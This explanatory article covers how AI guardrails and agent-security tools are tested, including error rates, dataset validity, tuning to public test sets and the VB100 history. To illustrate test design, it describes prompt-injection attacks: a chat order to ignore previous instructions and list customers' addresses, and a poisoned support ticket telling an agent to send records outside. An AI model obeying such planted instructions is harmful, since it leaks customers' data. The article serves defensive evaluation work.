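# Third-party evaluation of AI safety tools and the risk of tuning to fixed public test sets

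## What AI safety tools are and how their errors are counted

An AI safety tool is a product added to an AI model or agent to detect or stop attacks, harmful output or unsafe actions. An agent is an AI system that can use software tools and act on a user's behalf. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants or agents buy these products from cloud providers and security firms. A few laboratories that already tested firewalls have now set up programmes to test AI safety tools. Each result shows how a tool performed on one set of examples, but buyers need to know how it will perform on requests that nobody has written yet.

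Most of the products are guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of a model and allow or block it. The testing company NSS Labs calls them "AI Protection Systems" and defines them as controls that operate outside the model, application or agent. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, which the field calls alignment. As Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* explains, a guardrail doesn't change the model, so the vendor can update the guardrail without retraining the model. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells guardrails.

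Guardrails differ in what they look for. A prompt-injection detector searches for text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields. A content classifier sorts text into categories such as hate speech, violence or self-harm, and Meta's Llama Guard is an open example. An AI firewall is a gateway that carries all traffic to and from a model and usually combines both functions with a filter for leaked personal data. Akamai and Cloudflare sell such firewalls. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists 17 products, five of them with an open-source edition. The market is unsettled. Check Point now owns Lakera Guard, F5 owns CalypsoAI, and the developers of LLM Guard stopped maintaining it in July 2026. Because a test result applies to one version of one product,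 these changes make scores go out of date sooner.

### Two requests on their way through a guardrail

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a commercial laboratory's test plan, describes how a request passes through an AI firewall. Suppose a customer asks a retailer's customer-service assistant where a parcel is and types in a sixteen-digit order number. The retailer's software collects what the model needs to answer, such as the delivery record, and sends it to the firewall with the question. The firewall scans the question and the record for sensitive data and prompt injection. If it finds nothing, it forwards them to the model. The firewall then checks the model's reply for leaked information, toxic text and malicious code before the customer sees it.

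A crude filter would block even this harmless request, because sixteen digits look like a payment card number. SecureIQLab includes this case among eight scenarios of legitimate traffic, and expects a tool to check the context and whether the digits pass the checksum used for card numbers before it blocks anything.

An attacker opens the same chat window and types an order to ignore all previous instructions and list the last ten customers' addresses. The firewall may block the message. If it doesn't, the model may still refuse. If the model complies, the output check can stop the reply before it reaches the attacker. The attacker gets the data only if all three defenses fail. The attacker could also hide the order in a web page or document that the assistant reads while helping another user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

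A tester has to decide which of these outcomes count in the tool's favour. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of security vendors and testing laboratories, covers this in its June 2026 draft of *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*. Under the draft, a tester records a refusal by the model separately and gives the product no credit for it. The draft also separates prevention, where the product stops the harm, from detection, where it identifies the attack and records or reports it but the harm may still occur. In everyday use, "detection rate" covers both, so a buyer should check whether a tool that "caught" an attack also stopped it.

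A test by Unit 42 shows why the rule about refusals matters. Unit 42 ran 123 attacks against the guardrails of three cloud platforms, and no platform's output filter blocked more than two harmful replies. In many cases the model had already refused to help, so the filter had nothing to block. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how good the filters are.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and operating point

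A test set is the collection of test cases on which a tester scores a tool, and each test case is one input or scenario with a known correct outcome. Two kinds of error are possible. The tool can miss an attack (a false negative) or flag something harmless (a false positive). Testers express them as rates:

- detection rate = attacks caught ÷ all attacks in the test set
- false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs in the test set

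The detection rate and the false positive rate have different denominators, and neither can replace the other. A tool that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%, but it also blocks every harmless input. For this reason, AMTSO wants false positives reported separately and not included in an overall attack score.

The rates also depend on how the customer sets the tool. A typical filter computes a suspicion score for each text and blocks any text that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The chosen setting is called the tool's operating point. The names of settings can be confusing. Unit 42 notes that the strictest setting is commonly called "Low", for low tolerance of risk.

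Unit 42 put all three platforms on their strictest settings and sent each the same 123 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Platform 1's input filter blocked 65 attacks (53%) and one harmless prompt. Platform 2 blocked 112 attacks (91%) and six harmless prompts. Platform 3 blocked 114 attacks and 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were questions about mathematics. Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2, which could easily be chance, but it also wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts, which is too large a difference to be chance. Because Unit 42 tested each platform at only one setting, we don't know whether Platform 3 would match Platform 2 on a milder one. Unit 42 finished the tests before 10 March 2025 and withheld the platforms' names, so the figures illustrate the trade-off between catching attacks and allowing harmless prompts well but are a poor guide to today's products.

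Neither rate tells the customer how many of the tool's alarms will be real. That depends on how common attacks are. Take 10,000 requests of which 100 are attacks, and a tool that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. It catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless requests, which makes 198 false alarms. Of 293 alarms in all, 95 are real, or about 32%. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of attacks among all requests:

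share of alarms that are real = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same arithmetic works for Unit 42's three platforms if we assume their measured rates would hold on live traffic where one request in a hundred is an attack.

| Tool | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Platform 1 | 53 | 10 | 84% |
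| Platform 2 | 91 | 59 | 61% |
| Platform 3 | 93 | 1,297 | 7% |

If the tool only raises alerts, an analyst in the worked example reads 293 of them to find 95 attacks. If it blocks, it turns away 198 legitimate users. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 49%. Vendors tend to advertise the detection rate, but at this traffic mix the false-positive rate has far more effect on whether staff can tolerate the product.

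Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than live traffic does, because testers need enough attacks to get a meaningful measurement. SecureIQLab used 1,608 attack payloads and 1,487 benign requests to test twelve web-application firewalls (products that protect websites and, in some cases, now also filter traffic to AI models). On that mix, 98% of the alarms from the tool in the worked example would be real. The tool's two error rates can in principle carry over from test to use, but the share of real alarms depends on how common attacks are, so each customer has to recompute it from an estimate of its own traffic.

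### Testers and their independence

Commercial laboratories such as SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, both in Austin, Texas, test security products as a business. Academic groups more often build collections of attacks and publish them so that others can repeat their experiments. A standards body like AMTSO writes guidance and leaves the testing to laboratories. Its members come from both sides of the table: the draft guidelines name contributors from the vendors Gen Digital, F-Secure and Avira, and from the testers AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. Vendors also test themselves. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, a product called DKnownAI Guard competes with three rivals in a test meant to validate DKnownAI Guard. Some testers fit none of these descriptions. Mozilla.ai, for example, ran other developers' open-source guardrails on unfamiliar tasks for its article *Can Open-Source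 Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*

Results come as certificates, scores or rankings, and the older security market has examples of each. A certificate is a yes-or-no statement that a product reached a pass threshold, such as the "APPROVED" and "CERTIFIED" labels awarded by the laboratory AV-Comparatives. A score is a number, such as the 98.85% for security effectiveness that NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives one product. A ranking orders several products by their results on the same test. SecureIQLab (2026) ranked twelve cloud firewalls, with security scores from 36.3% to 98.5%.

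A certificate does not show by how much a product passed, and a score on its own does not show how competitors would have done. A ranking is more informative, unless many products are bunched at the top. In SecureIQLab's test of web-application firewalls, nine of the twelve products scored 100% on prompt injection and the weakest scored 35%. The scores alone do not show whether all nine are excellent or the attacks were too easy or too familiar.

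A test's independence depends on who pays for it, who chooses the products, and who decides what to publish. The same tester is often independent in some of these respects but not in others.

SecureIQLab (2026) states that it funds its AI firewall test entirely by itself. Under its test plan, vendors may use their results in marketing once they have bought the marketing rights. Vendors therefore pay after the scoring, and mainly those with good results have a reason to pay. This need not distort any individual score, but it gives a laboratory an interest in having good results to sell. Vendors value such results. Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report*, for example, advertises a "perfect 100% score" from SecureIQLab's cloud firewall test.

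The choice of products matters because whoever makes it can leave out the competitor most likely to win. SecureIQLab published its selection criteria and a list of 18 products under consideration. The evaluation of DKnownAI Guard compared it with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera, which are respectable competitors but were chosen by a party with an interest in the result. SecureIQLab also keeps editorial control over what it publishes, whereas a vendor that tests its own product can withhold a bad result.

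NSS Labs wrote two white papers on AI security with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One of the papers lists the questions a buyer should ask vendors. This collaboration falls well short of paying for a score, but it may have given three companies that NSS Labs was going to test some influence over what buyers consider important.

Third-party evaluation of these tools is very new. NSS Labs (2026) announced its programme on 23 March 2026 and described it as "one of the industry's first". Two days later SecureIQLab announced what it called the first independent methodology for validating AI security products. Both descriptions are the companies' own, and whether they hold depends on what one counts, since Unit 42, which is part of a vendor, had compared three platforms a year earlier. AMTSO (2026) reported in June that its newest working group had developed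 the guidelines for agent security "at speed", and AMTSO's *Documents* page lists them as adopted on 2 September 2026.

### Known test cases and new ones

An independent tester can still produce a misleading score if the vendor knew the test cases beforehand. A public test set is one that anyone, including the vendor, can read before the test. A withheld test set is one that the vendor cannot read before the test. A renewed test set is one in which the tester replaces some or all of the cases for each round of testing. A withheld set can also be renewed, but a tester can instead withhold the same cases for years.

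Unit 42 took its 123 attacks from a public set, JailbreakBench, and chose prompts that had already worked against a model. The makers of all three platforms could have read those prompts. The study contains no evidence that any of them tuned a filter to the set, but it could not have detected such tuning. The new commercial programmes disclose less. SecureIQLab's plan gives the aim of each scenario but not the prompts, and according to CIO Influence, vendors in the NSS Labs programme do not get full access to the test cases in advance.

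A tool's score on a public test set can overstate how well it handles new cases if the vendor has tuned the tool to that set. Suppose the tool in the worked example earned its 95% on a public test set. If its filter recognises the general form of an attack, it should catch roughly 95 of the next 100 attacks of the same kind. If the vendor adjusted the filter until it caught those particular prompts, the published figures would be the same, but it might catch only 70 of the next 100. The public-unseen gap, which is a tool's score on public test cases minus its score on cases new to it, would then be 25 percentage points. Tuning can also make the published false-positive rate too low, because a vendor that has read the harmless test cases can exempt them. A rate of 2% in the test might then become 6% in use, or 594 false alarms where the buyer expected 198.

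## How a test set is built and which test cases are valid

A test set can mislead buyers even if no vendor has seen it, because some of its attacks may be unable to do harm and thousands of its cases may be copies of a few originals. To avoid this, a tester states what the product claims to do, lists the attack types, collects cases, labels them, adds harmless cases that resemble attacks, removes near-duplicates and freezes the version. AMTSO's draft guidelines for products that protect agents, version 0.1 of 18 June 2026, cover most of these steps.

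The rules below come from version 0.1, which was open for public comment until 20 July. AMTSO (2026) reported that month that its working group would review the comments, so the text AMTSO adopted in September may differ.

One example illustrates most of the steps. A company runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up records in a database and can send data to web addresses. An attacker files a ticket containing a hidden instruction to send ten customers' records to an outside address.

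### From the product's claim to a list of attacks

The tester starts from the vendor's claim about the product, because it determines which cases are fair. For example, AMTSO says a product that doesn't process images or audio should lose no points for missing an attack hidden in a picture. NSS Labs (2026) similarly tests each product against its publicly documented features. The drawback is that a narrow product that scores 98% and a broad one that scores 90% may have faced quite different attacks, so a buyer needs to see which cases the tester left out as well as the score.

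Next comes the list of attack types. AMTSO sorts them by the route that the malicious influence takes:

- direct input, where the attacker types into the agent's normal channel
- content that the agent retrieves, such as web pages, emails and tickets
- the agent's tools and extensions, for example a tool that changes its behaviour after the customer has approved it
- outbound actions, such as sending data or changing a file
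- memory and messages, through which a malicious instruction can reach a later task or another agent

AMTSO ranks these by relevance and advises testers with limited resources to start with the most relevant. An attack can combine routes, as the one on the support agent does when it arrives in retrieved content and does its harm through an outbound action. One product might find the hidden text in the ticket, and another might ignore the ticket but block the transfer. AMTSO wants both to receive the same credit, since the customer's data stays safe either way.

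If a tester collected only isolated prompts, a product that works by blocking transfers would have nothing to block and would score zero. AMTSO therefore warns testers against a collection that overfits to one vendor's architecture, one model, one agent platform or one type of prompt injection. This overfitting comes from the tester, and it can favour one product over another even before any vendor tunes its product to the test.

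### Collecting and labelling the cases

Testers can take cases from public collections, get them from researchers or vendors, or write their own. AMTSO accepts all of these sources but asks testers to disclose where the cases came from and what they were for. Cases from vendors need particular care because they can inflate the supplier's own score. Suppose vendor A supplied 80 of the 200 attacks in a test set, and its product catches all 80. If the product also catches 60% of the other 120, its score is 152 out of 200, or 76%. A rival that catches 60% of each group scores only 60%, although it did just as well on the attacks that A did not supply. AMTSO tells testers to avoid giving one vendor's cases disproportionate weight and, where feasible, to report how many came from each vendor.

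A test case for a simple filter can be labelled with one word, "attack" or "harmless", but an agent case needs more detail. AMTSO recommends that a direct prompt-injection scenario specify the user's legitimate goal, the malicious instruction, the available tools, the expected unsafe outcome and the point at which a product could reasonably step in. Testers should also classify each case by attack route, target, environment, type of harm, severity and the abilities the agent needs. In the example, the agent needs database and network access, and the harm is data exposure. These labels let a reader check whether a product with a 90% detection rate misses every attack of one kind.

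Wrong labels make scores a less accurate measure of a tool's quality. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases labeled "attack" are really harmless. A perfect tool would flag the other 950 and score 95%. A tool that scored 99% would rank higher, even though it must have flagged at least 40 harmless texts.

### Faults in public datasets

HiddenLayer, a security company that develops a prompt-injection detector, reviewed twelve public datasets for testing such detectors. It recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected six. The review is undated, but it includes results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

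HiddenLayer's first complaint is that the datasets become outdated. Developers train their detectors on known attacks, which inflates detection rates on those attacks. Model developers also fix the weaknesses that made the attacks work. Many datasets still contain a large share of weak "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to act as if it had no rules.

It also found that dataset creators mix different problems under one label. Some entries labeled "prompt injection" simply ask for toxic or politically biased text and use no attack technique. A dataset from the company deepset, with 662 entries in English, German and French, consists mainly of attempts to elicit politically biased speech. HiddenLayer considers it useful for testing political guardrails. A detector that looks for hijacked instructions could miss many of these entries and still work as intended.

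HiddenLayer believes too much of the data comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which participants try to break a system to reach a set goal. The HackAPrompt dataset has 602,000 entries, and a significant portion of them are attempts to make a model print "I have been PWNED". A vendor that optimised for this dataset would get a good detector of that phrase. Another dataset has 82 entries, apparently from one person's attempts to extract a password in one contest.

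Size was a poor guide to quality. Four of the six datasets HiddenLayer rejected have between 280,000 and 602,000 entries, while the largest one it recommended has 60,000. HiddenLayer applies its criteria somewhat inconsistently, since it criticises HackAPrompt for having no labels but two of the four datasets it recommends have none either. A tester would have to label those two before computing a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

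HiddenLayer checked its opinions by sending samples from HackAPrompt and three of the better datasets to three language models, with about 250 samples for each combination on average. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts substantially less often than the malicious prompts in the better datasets, which HiddenLayer took as confirmation that HackAPrompt's attacks are weak. This evidence is limited, since a model may answer a prompt because it is harmless or because the attack worked, and HiddenLayer concedes that the strongest attacks produce very few refusals. One of the better datasets also had a low refusal rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which HiddenLayer attributed to a flaw in its grading.

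HiddenLayer has an interest in the outcome of its review, since it offers customers its own datasets and attack testing, and it ends the review by recommending independent security companies like itself. But the datasets it reviewed are public, so anyone can check its complaints that HackAPrompt lacks labels and repeats one goal. Those complaints are more reliable than the overall ranking, which rests on HiddenLayer's professional opinion.

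### The validity rule

Under AMTSO's central rule, a test case is normally valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment when the security product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene. For the support agent, the tester switches the product off and submits the poisoned ticket. If the ten records arrive at the outside address, the case is valid. If nothing arrives, the tester shouldn't count the case against a product that lets the ticket through.

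The tester has to do this safely, and AMTSO recommends using synthetic customer records and an "outside" address that the tester controls. The same run, with the product switched off, should also include harmless tasks. An agent that can't complete an ordinary ticket without the product will also fail with it, and the tester might wrongly blame the product.

Antivirus testing has an older counterpart to this rule. In 2009, AMTSO published advice on validating malware samples. A malware file may no longer work because the server it contacts is gone, and agent attacks can stop working for the same reason. If only the attacker's server is missing, the tester may emulate it and keep the case, provided the unsafe outcome can still be verified.

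Under this rule, whether a text is a valid attack depends on the system it targets. The hidden instruction in the ticket is dangerous to an agent with database and network access but useless against a chatbot without either. A public dataset of prompts usually comes without the agent, the tools or the data, so a tester who downloads one still has to find out which prompts cause harm in the test environment. HiddenLayer's refusal check can't replace this step because it treats refusals as a sign that a prompt is threatening. Under AMTSO's rule, a prompt that the unprotected model always refuses is not a valid attack on that system.

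A vendor could reasonably object that its customers want alerts on failed attacks too, since an attacker who tries to steal records and is refused by the model may try something better next time. A tester can address this by reporting alerts on failed attacks separately. AMTSO suggests that such cases may still serve as harmless or control scenarios. Using them as harmless cases seems unwise, because a product would then be given a false positive for blocking a real attack.

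The validity rule also makes it harder to avoid the overfitting that AMTSO warns about. If the tester keeps only the attacks that work on one model, the test set gradually becomes a list of that model's weaknesses. Testing on several models reduces the problem but multiplies the number of runs.

### When a model update disables an attack

Suppose the support agent followed the hidden instruction last month but now refuses because its model has been updated. AMTSO lists this as one way a scenario becomes inactive. The case is no longer valid on this system, even though the product and the ticket haven't changed.

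The way a tester counts attacks that the model now refuses by itself can change a product's score a great deal. Suppose 200 attacks all succeeded without protection last month, and a product that monitors outgoing transfers stopped 150 of them, or 75%. After an update, the model itself refuses 80 of the attacks, mostly easy ones, including 75 that the product had stopped. Only the other 120 now reach the product, which stops 75 of them, as it did before the update.

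| How the tester counts the 80 refused attacks | Score after the update |
|---|---|
| As successes for the product | 155 of 200 (78%) |
| As misses by the product | 75 of 200 (38%) |
| Not at all, as AMTSO's rule implies | 75 of 120 (63%) |

The first method credits the product with the model's work. The second penalises it for attacks it had no chance to stop. AMTSO's method avoids both errors, but the score still falls from 75% to 63% because the remaining attacks are harder. A reader comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that the product had got worse.

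Leaving out the refused attacks also discards cases that matter to other buyers, because a company whose agent runs on a different model, or on last month's version, may still be vulnerable to all 80. The tester can keep those cases by running them on a model that still obeys them and reporting the results for each model separately. The tester can also use a scripted agent that always follows the injected instruction. AMTSO allows synthetic agents if the report explains which behaviour was real and which was simulated, but a script can't show how a product would work with a real model's varied responses. The draft also makes an exception for tests whose stated purpose is to measure how a product behaves when the model refuses.

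Sometimes the update arrives in the middle of a test. AMTSO recommends running the attacks without protection both before and after the main test. If an attack works in the first check and fails in the second, something changed in between, and the report should note it. To tell which products ran before the change and which ran after, the tester also needs dated records of each run or more frequent checks.

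### Deciding what happened in each run

AMTSO divides the results into six outcomes. Applied to the poisoned ticket, they look like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Credit to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stops the transfer | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the records leave | Detection only |
| Model refusal | The model declines without help from the product | None |
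| Model recognition | The model remarks that the ticket looks suspicious, but the records leave | None |
| Missed | The records leave and the product does nothing | None |
| Inconclusive | The tester can't establish what happened | None |

Testers should base these decisions on what they can observe, which AMTSO prefers to the vendor's own account. The best evidence here is whether the records reached the controlled address. This evidence matters most when a product reports only a total number of detections, because the tester can't match a total to individual attacks.

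Under AMTSO's definitions, a product also counts as preventing harm if it asks the user to approve the transfer. A product could exploit this by requesting approval for every action and leaving the decision to a tired employee. A test in which the simulated user always clicks "no" would overstate how well that product prevents harm. AMTSO asks testers to distinguish automatic blocking from user approval and to describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable user enough information to decide.

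It can be hard to tell whether the product or the model prevented the harm. For example, a product might mark the ticket as untrusted, after which the model declines to follow it. AMTSO gives the product credit for a refusal only if the product demonstrably caused it. Repeating the test with and without the product helps establish this. If the records leak in eight of ten unprotected runs but only one of ten protected runs, the product probably made the difference, even if the logs of the other nine protected runs show only a polite refusal.

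Each test case needs to be run more than once because a language model can respond differently to the same input. AMTSO asks testers to report the distribution of outcomes and the margin of error instead of a single pass or fail, and lets them choose the number of runs. With too few runs, a tester can discard a valid case because it looks harmless. If the unprotected agent obeys the ticket one time in ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that it will not obey it in any of three trial runs. It takes 22 runs to bring that chance below 10%.

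Between runs, the tester normally resets the agent's conversation, memory, files and database so that one attack doesn't affect the next. But a reset prevents a full test of some attacks. For example, a malicious tool may behave properly when the customer installs it and change a week later, and a product might detect the change only by comparing the tool with an earlier record of it. If the tester erases the product's memory in between, the test doesn't cover that ability, and AMTSO wants the report to mention this gap.

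### Harmless cases that resemble attacks

Harmless test cases that use ordinary questions are easy. AMTSO wants testers to include authorised work that looks risky, such as an analyst's database queries, a bulk export to an approved internal destination, or a developer-requested scan for exposed passwords. The harmless scenarios among SecureIQLab's 32 also include quoted malicious text and multilingual input, according to its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026).

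The most informative harmless case differs from an attack only in the detail that makes the attack harmful. For the support agent, this could be a manager's ticket asking for the same ten records to be sent to the company's own reporting system. The wording may be almost identical, so the product has to check who asked and where the data will go. Without such pairs, a filter could score well by learning an irrelevant difference, such as the attacks in the test set being longer than the harmless texts.

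The share of difficult cases in a test set affects the false-positive rate as much as the product does. Suppose a tool wrongly flags two of 1,000 ordinary requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones that look risky. Its overall false-positive rate is 2%. A shop whose customers ask about parcels would see about 0.2%, while a security team that handles suspicious text all day could see nearly 20%. AMTSO recommends breaking false positives down by type of work and by how badly they affect users, which would let both buyers find the rate that applies to them.

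### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

A tester who pools public datasets can end up counting the same prompt several times, because some datasets reuse others. Of the datasets that HiddenLayer rejected, one is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt and another combines several existing datasets. The AMTSO draft has no rule on duplicates, but the usual remedy is to delete exact copies and then search for texts that differ only slightly. It also makes sense to compare newly written cases with public datasets, because a lightly reworded public prompt is hardly new to a vendor that trained a filter on the original.

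Testers also create variants on purpose by translating, encoding or rewording one attack, called a seed, to see whether the product still catches it. This is a useful test of how well the product handles disguised attacks, but it makes the test set look larger than it is. When NSS Labs advertises "hundreds of thousands of attack variations", the number of distinct attacks matters more than the total.

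The reason is that variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. Count each result as 1 if the tool catches the attack and 0 if it misses, and let *v* be the variance of a single result. With *n* independent results, the variance of their average is *v*/*n*. Now suppose the results come in groups of *m* variants per seed, and any two results in a group have correlation *r*. The sum of one group then has *m* variance terms of size *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms of size *rv*. This makes the variance of the overall average larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The test is therefore only as precise as one with fewer independent cases:

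effective size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

A test set of 100,000 variants built from 500 seeds has 200 variants per seed. If the correlation between variants of the same seed is 0.5, the effective size is 100,000 divided by 100.5 (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 1,000.

| Correlation between variants of a seed | Effective size of 100,000 variants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,785 |
| 0.5 | 995 |
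| 1 | 500 |

If a tool detects 90% of attacks, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points on 100,000 independent attacks, but about 1.9 points on a test set with an effective size of 995. A one-point lead over a rival that would look decisive with the smaller margin could easily be due to chance with the larger one.

Adding more variants barely increases the effective size. Doubling them to 400 per seed raises it only from 995 to 998. If the tester instead writes 500 more seeds and makes 100 variants of each of the 1,000, the total stays at 100,000 but the effective size almost doubles, to 1,980. Writing new attacks takes much more work than rewording old ones, which probably explains why large totals are so common.

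The correlation depends on the tool as well as the test set. A tool that recognises the idea behind an attack may catch all 200 variants, and a tool that doesn't may miss them all, so the correlation is close to 1 in both cases. A tool that reacts to particular words will catch some variants and miss others, which makes the correlation lower. To estimate the correlation, the tester has to record which seed each variant came from, and outsiders can check the estimate only if the tester publishes results by seed. The formula assumes that all seeds have the same number of variants and that different seeds are independent. If 300 of the 500 seeds use the same trick, the true effective size is probably even smaller than the formula gives.

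Repeated runs have the same effect. Running each of 50 scenarios 20 times produces 1,000 results, but if the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 95 independent results. The repetitions improve the estimate of how the product handles those 50 scenarios but add little information about other attacks.

### Fixing the version

Once the cases are final, the tester gives the test set a version number and does not change it during the round. Otherwise, two products could be scored on different cases under the same test name. For agents, the tester also has to record the environment, because a change in any part of it can make a valid case invalid. AMTSO's list of what to record includes the agent platform, the model and its version, the sampling settings, the tools and their permissions, and the product's version, policy settings and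 position in the system.

A tester can freeze its own files and tools, but a model that runs on its developer's servers may change without the tester's consent. AMTSO asks for the model version only "where available". If the developer doesn't reveal it, the best substitutes are the date of each run and the unprotected checks before and after it. AMTSO also wants testers to keep the raw prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions long enough for vendors to review them and, where appropriate, for others to verify the results. A vendor that disputes a miss can use those records to check whether the poisoned ticket still worked on the day of the test.

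## Pass thresholds and what a pass shows

A pass threshold is the score that a tool must reach for a laboratory to certify it. If a test has 100 attacks and the threshold is 95%, a tool that catches 95 passes and one that catches 94 fails, although luck alone can easily account for the difference. What a pass shows depends on the pass rule, the number of test cases, how many times the vendor could try, and how long ago the test took place.

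### Why a threshold needs two parts

A tool that blocks everything would pass any minimum detection rate, so the tester also has to set a maximum false-positive rate. If a laboratory required at least 90% detection and at most 1% false positives, then of the three cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested, only Platform 2 would pass. Without the false-positive limit, Platform 3 would also pass, although it flagged 13% of the harmless prompts.

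The tester has to measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the same setting. For example, a tool might catch 97% of attacks and flag 6% of harmless requests on its strict setting, and catch 85% and flag 0.5% on its mild one. Neither setting meets a threshold of at least 95% detection and at most 1% false positives. But the tool would appear to pass if the vendor quoted the detection rate from the strict setting and the false-positive rate from the mild one.

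The tester also has to choose the setting before the test. If a laboratory tries five settings and certifies the tool on whichever one passes, the vendor has had five chances to pass. The default setting is usually the easiest to defend because it's closest to what an average customer runs.

### VB100 and its malware list

The antivirus industry has used such a rule since January 1998, when Virus Bulletin, a British security publication and test laboratory, launched its VB100 certificate. To earn it, a product on its default settings had to detect every "In the Wild" virus sample in the test and raise no false alarm on a set of clean files (Virus Bulletin, *VB100 news*, 2007).

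The viruses came from the WildList, a monthly list of viruses in circulation. Volunteers, most of whom worked for antivirus companies, compiled the reports. Participating vendors could also get the samples, so for them the WildList worked much like a public test set. Hawes (2008), writing for Virus Bulletin in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, acknowledged that "nothing on the list should be new to vendors".

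Advance access probably explains how so many products reached a perfect score. Virus Bulletin's later figures imply a test of roughly 2,400 to 3,200 malware samples. If those samples were new and independent, a product that catches 99.9% of such malware would catch all of them only 4% to 9% of the time. Yet 20 of 37 products earned the certificate in a round on Windows Vista Service Pack 1. According to eWeek, the other 17 included products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro.

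Critics doubted that the list was a good basis for certification. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, had already examined its problems at a 1999 conference in *The WildList*. In 2007 vendors and testers discussed it at a workshop in Reykjavik. They agreed almost unanimously that it no longer measured how well a product protects users, as Virus Bulletin's *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (2007) reported. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!*, supplied the figures:

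- The list covered only malware that copies itself. Panda Software, a vendor, classed 83% of the new malware in the first half of 2007 as Trojan horses, which don't, and 8% as worms, which do.
- Only 11 of the 84 listed reporters had anything to report in May 2007.
- The list gained 13 samples a month on average between 1995 and 2007. By 2007 AV-Test, the laboratory where Marx and Dessmann worked, was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month.
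- The malware was usually 40 to 70 days old when an issue came out. Some testers then used a three-month-old issue so that vendors had time to add every sample.

Marx and Dessmann also saw a conflict of interest. The company that owned the WildList, which was not Virus Bulletin, sold product certifications, so it could earn more if the list was easy to pass. They inferred this motive from the economics and did not show that anyone had acted on it.

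Other critics focused on the effects of the all-or-nothing rule. In *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, Seltzer (2008) found two Windows 95 viruses on the April 2008 list. A product could fail for missing one of them, although they almost certainly didn't run on the newer systems for which vendors sought certificates. A product that recognised new malware by its general features got no credit for it. AV-Comparatives suggested that some vendors failed because they did not receive the sample collection. Harley and Lee reported in *Call of the WildList* that some vendors withdrew from tests that relied heavily on the list.

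Hawes replied that Virus Bulletin had never offered the certificate as proof that a product detects all known malware. It was meant as a regular measure of whether a vendor was competent and reliable, and a single pass or failure meant little by itself. Mary Landesman added in *The wild WildList* (Virus Bulletin, 2007) that a clear standard had improved detection across the industry. Both defences are reasonable, but accepting them means accepting the critics' main point. Adding every listed sample on time shows that a vendor does its routine work, but it is little evidence of how well the vendor's product detects malware that isn't on the list.

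A failure could be just as hard to interpret. The home edition of CA's antivirus product missed about 20 WildList samples in late 2007, while the corporate edition did not have this problem. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 update* (2007) traced the failure to old detection files that CA had submitted by mistake, partly because of an office move, so customers with automatic updates should have had better protection than the result suggested.

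### From a perfect score to 75%

The test changed in stages. In August 2011, the WildList Organization released an extended list that also included malware that doesn't copy itself, according to the security vendor Cyren. Virus Bulletin later dropped the all-or-nothing rule in version 1.1 of its method and began awarding grades in version 1.4.

| VB100 rule | Malware the product may miss | False alarms allowed |
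|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None (in a set that had grown to 480,000 clean files) |
| Version 1.1 | 0.5%, or about 12 to 16 samples | 0.01% of about 100,000 files, or 9 to 10 |
| Version 1.4 | 25% of 1,000 to 2,000 samples | 0.05% of 100,000 files, or 50 |

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* for version 1.1 justifies the first relaxation as a better reflection of real use. The old limit on false alarms was severe. A product that wrongly flags one clean file in a million would still have failed a test of 480,000 clean files about 38% of the time.

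Version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* gives a product a D for detecting at least 75% of malware, a C for 85%, a B for 90%, an A for 97% and an A+ for 99.5%. The pass threshold is still 75% detection and 0.05% false positives, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. The permitted miss rate, 25%, is therefore 500 times the permitted false positive rate. This makes sense for software that scans huge numbers of harmless files, and guardrails need a similarly lopsided rule because most of their traffic is harmless too.

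The drop in the pass threshold from 100% to 75% does not necessarily mean that standards fell, because the two figures come from different kinds of test. The old threshold applied to WildList samples, which vendors could study in advance. Virus Bulletin now uses malware it has recently encountered and changes the samples from test to test. A product that scores 90% on these samples may well protect users better than one that scored 100% on the WildList. Nobody can convert one score into the other without running both tests on the same product.

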